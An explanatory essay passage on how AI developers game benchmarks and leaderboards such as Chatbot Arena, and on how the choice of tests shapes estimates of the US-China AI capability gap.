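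The secrecy still did damage, because for a month readers of the o3 announcement could not know they had a reason to ask for such a check. The funding itself is harder to object to, since expert problems are expensive and few organizations other than the developers pay for tests of this kind. Government testers can also check published scores. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, did so when it compared the scores reported by the Chinese developer DeepSeek with its own results.

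### How a score steers training

A score can shape a model long before its release, because managers may set a target such as beating a rival's latest result on a coding test. Labs seldom publish these targets, so most of the evidence about them comes from former employees, competitors and the finished models.

Once a team has a target, it can look for training data that resembles the test. The most direct method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful attempts more likely. Most benchmarks consist of tasks with a scoring rule, so they are easy to imitate. If a benchmark tests whether models can fix bugs in open-source software, a team can take thousands of bugs from other projects, write automated tests for them, and train on those. Andrej Karpathy, one of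 OpenAI's founders, wrote in his review of 2025 that teams build training tasks that closely resemble those in benchmarks, and called training on the test set "a new art form". Branford and Kraft report the same suspicion about SWE-bench, the coding benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified derives. Neither Karpathy nor Branford and Kraft say how common the practice is.

Training a model on tasks that imitate a benchmark is harder to detect than contamination, in which the training data contains the test items themselves. A search for copied items will find nothing, because there are none. A held-out test may not help either if its hidden items have the same format as the public ones, because the model has practised that format. This kind of training is also not clearly wrong, since working through thousands of bugs is a sensible way to learn to fix them.

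A developer's last chance to influence a score comes when it chooses which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical project ending with several candidate models that differ in their final training. Their overall quality is similar, but each is better at different things, so a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can settle the choice. The leaderboard then determines which model customers get, even if nobody looked at it during training.

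### A lab with two tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the multitask principal-agent model, now standard in economics, in 1991. In this model, a principal wants several things done, an agent decides how to divide its effort among them, and the principal can reward only what it can measure. *Optimal Aggregation Mechanisms for AI Benchmarking and Platinum Benchmarks* applies the model to AI. The principal is a benchmark designer who chooses how much each item counts, and the agent is a lab that must spend resources on every improvement.

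To illustrate the model, suppose a lab has 100 weeks of work to divide between coding skill and security, meaning how well its AI avoids writing code that attackers can exploit. The gain in each equals the square root of the weeks spent on it, so earlier weeks help more than later ones. The value to users is the sum of the two gains, so both count equally.

If the lab splits its time evenly, each gain is √50, or about 7.1, and users get a total of 14.1. Suppose instead that a benchmark scores only coding and the lab cares only about the score. It spends all 100 weeks on coding, where the gain rises to √100, or 10. The gain in security is zero, so users get a total of 10. The score has gone up by 41 percent, but the value to users has fallen by 29 percent.

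Adding security to the benchmark helps, but a small weight helps less than one might expect. If coding counts for 80 percent of the score and security for 20 percent, the lab scores highest when the ratio of coding weeks to security weeks is the square of the ratio of their weights. The weights are 4 to 1, so the lab spends 16 weeks on coding for every week on security. That comes to about 94 weeks on coding and 6 on security, and users get about 12.1.

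This result assumes that work on coding does nothing for security. Suppose each week of coding work also improves security as much as half a week of security work would, perhaps because a model that understands programs better makes fewer dangerous mistakes. If the lab spends all its time on coding, users get √100 + √50, or about 17.1. An even split would give them √50 + √75, or about 15.7. In this case, the lab that cares only about its score also serves its users best. Most of the disagreement about whether benchmark training is harmful is about the size of this spillover, which has to be estimated separately from this calculation.

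*Optimal Aggregation Mechanisms* recommends that designers stop giving every item equal weight, because a plain average rewards labs for working on items that are trivial, irrelevant to society or mostly noise. It proposes extra weight for "platinum items", which measure precisely, test something people value, and take comparatively few resources for a lab to improve on. The proposal assumes that whoever chooses the weights has the public's interests in mind, but in a release announcement the lab chooses which benchmarks to show, and it can do so after seeing its scores.

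### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, seemed harder to game than a fixed test because visitors keep asking new questions. Singh and colleagues examined how it worked in practice by combining records of about 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The group was led by researchers at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they say they became suspicious when one of those models seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

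The study's best-known finding is about tests of unreleased models. Arena let developers enter several variants of a model under invented names, see how each one did, and then decide which to release. Singh and colleagues sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and traced 27 such variants to Meta, ten to Google, and none to an academic lab. Meta had entered another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

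Meta was preparing its Llama 4 models at the time. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the developer with 27 private variants made one public, and it ranked second on the leaderboard. Meta released a different model for download. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta had customized the leaderboard entry to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

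Arena also gave developers its visitors' questions, which had lasting value. A company that ran its model on its own servers received every question Arena sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. The shares differed partly because Arena showed some developers' models much more often. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of comparisons in a day, compared with at most 3.3 percent for Reka, a small start-up. Private variants also brought in more questions. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

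To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model. Each received the same amount of training, but with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the examples taken from Arena. They then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o, in place of human voters, compared each version's answers with those of a small Llama model.

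| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 23.5 percent | 66.5 percent |
| 30 percent | 42.7 percent | 64.4 percent |
| 70 percent | 49.9 percent | 65.9 percent |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. The three versions differed only in their data, so the result is good evidence that the data caused the extra wins. The MMLU score is weaker evidence that the gains were specific to Arena, because MMLU mainly tests whether a model can pick the right answer to an exam question, and a model could become much more helpful in conversation without improving at that. Arena's visitors are real people with real questions, so learning to satisfy them has some value, but they are not typical users.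 One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

A large sample of one month's questions also helps a developer prepare for the next month's test, because some questions repeat. Of the questions that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent came up again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues also question the ratings of models that drop out. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but they found that 205 of its 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of open ones. Meanwhile, the mix of questions changed. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, and a model that is good at Russian but no longer appears cannot benefit. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing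 one model halfway through also changed the order of the other three, because ratings depend partly on results against shared opponents.

### Why the best of 27 tests scores too high

Private testing raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating R, the rating each would reach with unlimited votes. After a limited number of votes, each measured rating is R plus a random error. Let σ be the standard deviation of that error, a measure of its typical size.

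Each variant has about a 2.28 percent chance of scoring more than 2σ above R. The chance that none of the 27 does is 0.9772^27, or about 0.54, so the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0σ above R, even though all 27 are equally good.

With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the error σ is about 11 rating points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with 3,000 votes it is about 6.3 points. The table shows how far the best variant's score exceeds its true rating on average.

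| Equally good variants | Excess in units of σ | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point lead means winning 53 percent of comparisons, an edge few users would notice. On a crowded leaderboard, it can still move a model up several places. Cohere tested this by entering two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. It also entered two versions of a larger model that its own tests had rated about equally. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

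Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect and got much larger figures. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Such results depend almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume.

### Arena's reply and its rules in 2026

Arena disputed most of the study. It said that the simulation was unrelated to its own data, and it estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. Arena added that the benefit disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher of two statistically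 equal scores still gains a few places until enough new votes arrive.

Fresh votes correct only for luck. If the 27 variants really differ, the developer will tend to pick the one that voters like best, and that variant will keep its high rating however many people vote. Arena regards this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The Llama 4 entry shows the limits of that argument, since the version Meta found that voters liked was not the model people could download.

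Arena had the better case on some other points. The 112 percent gain that Singh and colleagues highlight comes from ArenaHard, where the judge is an AI model, not from Arena's human voters. Arena's rules on testing unreleased models had also been public since March 2024, and it said any developer could use the service as far as capacity allowed. By Arena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The two sides disagreed about data shares largely because they defined open models differently. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 percent of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8 percent, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' own estimate is 38.6 percent when open-weight models are included.

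Arena's first public response did not mention the selection of the best variant. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that this disappointed him and asked for a note beside each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tried and their scores.

Arena changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes come in. This is stricter than what Arena had promised in its reply, which was to mark scores only for developers that tested more than ten models at once. Arena's rules as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested.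 Arena removes the model if the two differ, which closes the loophole Meta had used. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

Singh and colleagues had asked above all that Arena publish every variant's score and set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena did neither. Under a later version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple variants and get the results privately, and Arena shares conversations with them to help them improve their models. Readers of the leaderboard still cannot see how many variants a developer tested to get a score.

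Meanwhile, Arena has become a large business. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena earns money from companies whose products it ranks, much as the World Bank earned money from governments it ranked. Singh and colleagues think the unequal treatment may have grown out of a series of design choices and concessions to large developers, and they do not accuse Arena of selling ranks.

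Arena also has more decisions to make than it did when it only counted votes. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The leaderboard scores them on signals such as how often users have to correct them. On 30 September Arena changed one of these scores. The old formula gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes got none. The new one counts every turn that Arena can judge. Arena wrote that the old score had missed an advantage of the newest frontier models. The new formula is clearly more sensible, and Arena explained it publicly. But the change also favoured the most advanced developers, which are natural customers for Arena's evaluations, and the next choice between formulas may be less clear.

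### Whether training for benchmarks builds real ability

Many AI researchers would answer that all this matters little, because models trained to do well on tests have also become far more capable. In the two-task example, they think the spillover is large. Two of the hardest benchmarks of 2025 strongly support this view.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

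The second is FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose problems can take professional mathematicians weeks to solve. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, including the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

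Selective reporting cannot explain gains of this size. If an agent's true success rate on 240 projects were 2.5 percent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the best of 27 attempts would average about 4.5 percent. Memorization is also an implausible explanation, because most Remote Labor Index projects are private and the agent has to deliver a finished drawing or animation, not a short answer it could recall. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro had already done better on the problems OpenAI could not see than on those it could. The strong claim that benchmark scores have risen while the models stayed much the same is therefore false.

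How widely the new abilities extend is less certain. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of Tier 4, but in Anthropic's comparison it completed only about 21 percent of the freelance projects, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and about half as many as Fable 5.2. So a model can be nearly perfect at research mathematics without being equally good at paid creative and technical work. The difference may come partly from what each company chose to train for, and partly from the difficulty of judging animations automatically, which makes reinforcement learning harder. The published scores don't show how much each factor contributes.

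The Remote Labor Index may also become less informative as developers pay attention to it. In October 2025 no lab had been able to prepare for it, so the 2.5 percent score fairly measured what agents could do on unfamiliar projects. A year later every lab knew the format and could have commissioned thousands of similar projects and trained on them, without seeing any of the private ones. An agent trained this way would be better at such projects, which would benefit clients, but its score would overstate how well it handled remote work unlike the projects in the index. Researchers could measure the difference by giving the same agents new freelance jobs from fields the index leaves out and comparing the gains since 2025 on the two sets.

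Even a large gain on both sets would not show that the labs had divided their effort well. In the example with an 80 percent weight on coding, security still improves a little and users are better off than before the lab began, but they get about 14 percent less than an even split would have given them. A table of rising scores cannot show this shortfall, because no one built the model with the even split for comparison.

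## How the choice of test sets the gap between the United States and China

Anyone comparing American and Chinese AI can choose among many benchmarks, just as a company announcing a model can. People usually report the gap as a percentage or as a capability lag, the number of months by which one group's best model trails another's on a chosen measure. The gap matters in politics because the smaller it is, the less American limits on technology exports to China seem to be working. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was either two or eight months behind the best American models, depending on the tests.

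### Three estimates for one model

The US government's testers at CAISI published both figures. CAISI (2026) concluded from DeepSeek's reported scores that V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap was longer than two months. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4, which suggested that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". On DeepSeek's internal tests of work as an agent, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months earlier, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier. These internal results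 were therefore nearer to the eight-month estimate than to the two-month one.

### How CAISI turns test results into months

A student who gets 70 percent on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 90 percent on an easy exam. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate ability from the difficulty of the test, as the Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. The method estimates both at once from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many students and questions. CAISI treats AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

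p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θi is the model's ability and δj is the task's difficulty. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θi − δj). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well. It assumes that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply, and that a single ability explains success at both mathematics and hacking. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for CAISI's parent agency NIST, argue for related statistical models, which give testers better estimates of uncertainty and show which test items are hard.

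CAISI rescales the abilities to resemble chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten and a 200-point lead roughly triples them. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the evaluation, got 1,260 and V4 Pro got 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93 percent chance of success.

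Odds are easy to confuse with probability. The Decoder described a 400-point rise as "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task", which is impossible if the model already solves the task more than 10 percent of the time. The same difference in ratings also produces very different gaps in scores, depending on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task 10 percent of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 58 percent of the time, a lead of 48 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves it 90 percent of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is about 99 percent, a lead of 9 percentage points.

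CAISI converts ratings to months by plotting each country's best publicly released models by date and fitting a trend line to each group. V4 Pro's rating has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. Since V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, the American frontier gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, 28 points correspond to about half a month. But the margin of error covers only chance variation in the results, and the choice of tests can change the estimate much more.

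### What the selection of tests does

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks: three mathematics competitions, two science tests, two software engineering tests, one abstract reasoning test and one cybersecurity test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
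| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 7 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 3 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 | 33 |
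| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 4 points on the first six tests, all of them public, and by about 35 on the last three. CAISI names two of the nine tests as non-public, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, although some press reports have got this wrong. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen. For the cybersecurity test, CAISI selected 285 difficult challenges from an existing platform at Arizona State University.

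The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 explains where the two-month estimate comes from. V4 Pro averaged 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the six public tests, so CAISI's own runs agree with DeepSeek's published scores on tests of that kind. On the other three tests, Opus 4.6 led by about 16 points, so the choice of tests could produce such different lags without either side misreporting a score.

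The weights given to the tests also widen the gap. CAISI weights its five domains equally, then weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. For these nine tests, that means 20 percent each for the cybersecurity test and ARC-AGI-2, 10 percent for PortBench, and less than 7 percent for each mathematics competition. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst therefore carry half the weight. GPT-5.5 leads by 14 points in a plain average of the nine tests and by 20 in the weighted average. These averages are only an illustration, because CAISI applied its weights when it fitted the ratings, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Weighting domains equally is a reasonable convention, but it also implies that cybersecurity matters as much as all of mathematics.

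The gaps on the public tests are small partly because of saturation. No model can beat V4 Pro's 96 percent by more than 4 points, while the tougher tests left room for a larger gap. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests may cap scores well below 100 percent.

DeepSeek may also have trained more heavily for well-known tests, but these results are weak evidence of that. Its score fell by 30 points from SWE-bench Verified to the non-public PortBench, but the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by 32. DeepSeek's largest gap with the American models was on the cybersecurity test, whose challenges were not secret. A better check would be to write new questions in the same style as the public tests and see whether V4 Pro's scores dropped more than those of its American rivals.

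### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the US government, which restricts technology exports to China, and it had already criticized DeepSeek's earlier models in a September 2025 report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. An interest in the result is a reason to check CAISI's work, but outsiders could not fully do so because CAISI had promised a detailed description of PortBench but had not released the benchmark itself. V4 Pro's score on the cybersecurity test was also partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only a subset of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

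Removing PortBench reduces GPT-5.5's weighted lead in the illustration above from 20 points to about 17, and removing the cybersecurity test as well reduces it to about 12. Most of the remaining lead comes from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles belong to an outside foundation. Excluding both of the tests that CAISI made would therefore probably shorten the estimated lag of eight months, but V4 Pro would still be well behind GPT-5.5 on one of the harder tests.

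CAISI gave two main answers to the suspicion of bias. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked tests after seeing which ones V4 Pro failed. It had also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to rule out a bad setup. Both answers help, but only partly. A tester that has evaluated a company's earlier models has some idea of their weaknesses before it chooses benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of questions with short answers, so a correct setup there does not prove that V4 Pro performed at its best in long tasks that require tools.

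For those tasks, CAISI ran the models with the same standard agent software and limited how much text they could process. This tests the models under the same conditions, though a model may do better with software its developer designed for it. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such choices.

CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the cost comparison. CAISI had excluded any that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill. That is a fair way to find a close competitor, but it leaves out the expensive models against which V4 Pro's price would look best. A customer whose work resembles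 the six public tests might reasonably want to compare V4 Pro's cost with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which did no better on them, but the published figures would be of little use for that.

### Why 2.7 percent and 3 percent mean different things

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives a much smaller gap of 2.7 percent as of March 2026 and describes the American lead as "effectively closed." The figure comes from Arena ratings, which are based on visitors' votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

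The difference is 39 points, which is 2.7 percent of the lower rating and 2.6 percent of the higher one, so Stanford HAI evidently used the lower rating to get its figure of 2.7 percent. It did not do this consistently. It reports a 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3 percent in one place, using the higher rating, and as 3.4 percent in another, using the lower.

Neither calculation is very meaningful, because the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the two ratings would be 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4 percent. If it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6 percent. In both cases, the odds of one model beating the other would stay the same. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is 100 percent more than 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50 degrees, differ by 36 percent. By Stanford's method,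 V4 Pro's 460-point deficit on CAISI's scale would be 57.5 percent, which can't be meaningfully compared with 2.7 percent.

By the usual rating formula, a 39-point lead means that Opus 4.6 should win about 56 percent of its comparisons with the ByteDance model. This small lead supports the claim that visitors to the site saw little difference between the best American and Chinese models. It does not show that the models were almost equally good at writing software or solving hard scientific problems.

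When a rating gap is expressed as a percentage, people can easily compare it with figures in other units. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 percent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in scores on major benchmarks, not Arena ratings. The gap on Arena had also narrowed, but these figures don't show by how much.

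In October 2026 the Chinese state press reported another small gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the best Chinese models only about 3 percent behind, "the lowest on record". The newspaper credited the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, but did not name the test. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), identifies it as LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and other tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a newer model than V4 Pro, scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for the best Anthropic model.

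A test score has a meaningful zero, so dividing the 2.3-point difference by a score makes more sense than dividing a difference in ratings. The result still depends on whether one counts points earned or points missed. V4.1 Flash missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's model missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 percent larger. The ranking also makes the two countries look further apart than the percentage does. V4.1 Flash was sixth in the world, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, as 凤凰网科技 noted.

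Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A series based on one test is better evidence of a trend than figures from different tests. However, a percentage gap tends to shrink as scores rise, even if the weaker side is not catching up. A leader with three times its rival's odds of success on every task scores 75 percent when the rival scores 50, and about 96 percent when the rival scores 90. The lead falls from 25 points to about 6, although the odds ratio is the same. The decline from 15 to 3 percent was probably too fast to be due to this effect alone, but it may exaggerate how much ground Chinese developers gained.

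China Daily printed the LiveBench figure and Stanford's 2.7 percent in the same article, where they appear to confirm each other. But the article also quoted Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, who said that Chinese models were still weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. V4 Pro did worst in similar areas in CAISI's evaluation.

### Epoch's index and the lag over time

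Epoch AI, the research organization behind FrontierMath, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index also uses item response theory, but it gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, so tests that separate models more sharply have more influence on the result. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. In data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

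For 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average, and 8 points lower on the index. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison doesn't quite measure the gap between the two countries, because some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. Alibaba, for example, offered its Qwen3-Max model only as an online service.

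The 8-point gap is larger than a four-month lag would suggest. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. At that rate, a rise of 8 points would take about seven months. Scores jump when companies release new models, so the time since the frontier first reached a given score can be shorter or longer than the average pace implies.

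The index also changes as new results come in. In Epoch's data from around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 8.3 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. In the 2026 data, the same two models were 4.5 points apart. The difference is equivalent to about three months of progress at the frontier, although neither model had improved. Small changes in an estimated lag are therefore weak evidence about the two countries.

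Epoch's figures can help explain a disagreement about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasted it with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. Both charts could be consistent with the same lag in months. A follower that stays seven months behind will fall further behind in points when the leader speeds up. On Epoch's index, models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag at that pace would be 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag would be about 8 points.

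### Kimi K3 and later models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which renewed the argument over the gap between American and Chinese models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) compared several ways of measuring that gap. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, so by that count there was no lag. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

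The analyst scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, 58 percent of which consists of tests of agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch's index, the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from the available results. No American model had exactly the same score as Kimi K3, so the lower figure counts back to the first American model that scored above it and the higher figure to the one just below it. Scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models, which gave a lag of about six months but could hide a sudden improvement.

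All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it can be much longer. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it 11 months later, in March 2027, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. That forecast assumes that recent trends continue and relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. If the trends held, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would not catch up on Epoch's.

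*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, covers only hacking. In 41 tasks, a model had to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target, on 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models.

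The difference is large, but UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, and they calculated Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity rating from only the 41 browser tasks. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare what the models can do, but ordinary customers would get less help from the American models than the scores suggest. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

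Seven weeks after China Daily announced a record-low gap, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The causes included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The warning does not contradict the 3 percent figure, which describes scores in September, because it is about how far Chinese developers may fall behind later.

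### Which figure answers which question

Arena measures which answers people like, so its 39 points are relevant to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers. A company that wants help with routine programming or scientific questions would learn more from the six public tests, on which V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6. The eight-month estimate is more useful for judging how V4 Pro handles difficult and less familiar work. Security officials should look at the cybersecurity results themselves, because strength in mathematics can offset a weakness in hacking in a combined rating.

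Epoch's index is the best of these sources for judging whether China is catching up over the long run, because it applies one method to several years of models. Its average gap of seven months is close to CAISI's eight, which makes CAISI's estimate more credible, although the two use similar methods and some of the same public tests. Forecasts of how long an American advantage will last are the least certain estimates. They also depend on whether one counts models that companies have built but not released, and CAISI's trend lines leave those models out.

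Measures of capability can't show which country's models people will use. After DeepSeek released V4 Pro, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026), an American think tank, argued that the company may not have to win the performance race to change the politics of AI, since anyone can download and modify its model. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It ranked sixth on LiveBench at the time.

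## What national competition over scores changes inside labs

A ranking of countries affects a lab only if somebody who controls money, chips or contracts acts on it. The South Korean government openly scores the country's AI developers partly on a global index and gives computing power to those it keeps. American labs mostly cite Chinese progress when they ask for laws. It is harder to show that this progress changes how they build or test their models.

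### South Korea's contest for a national model

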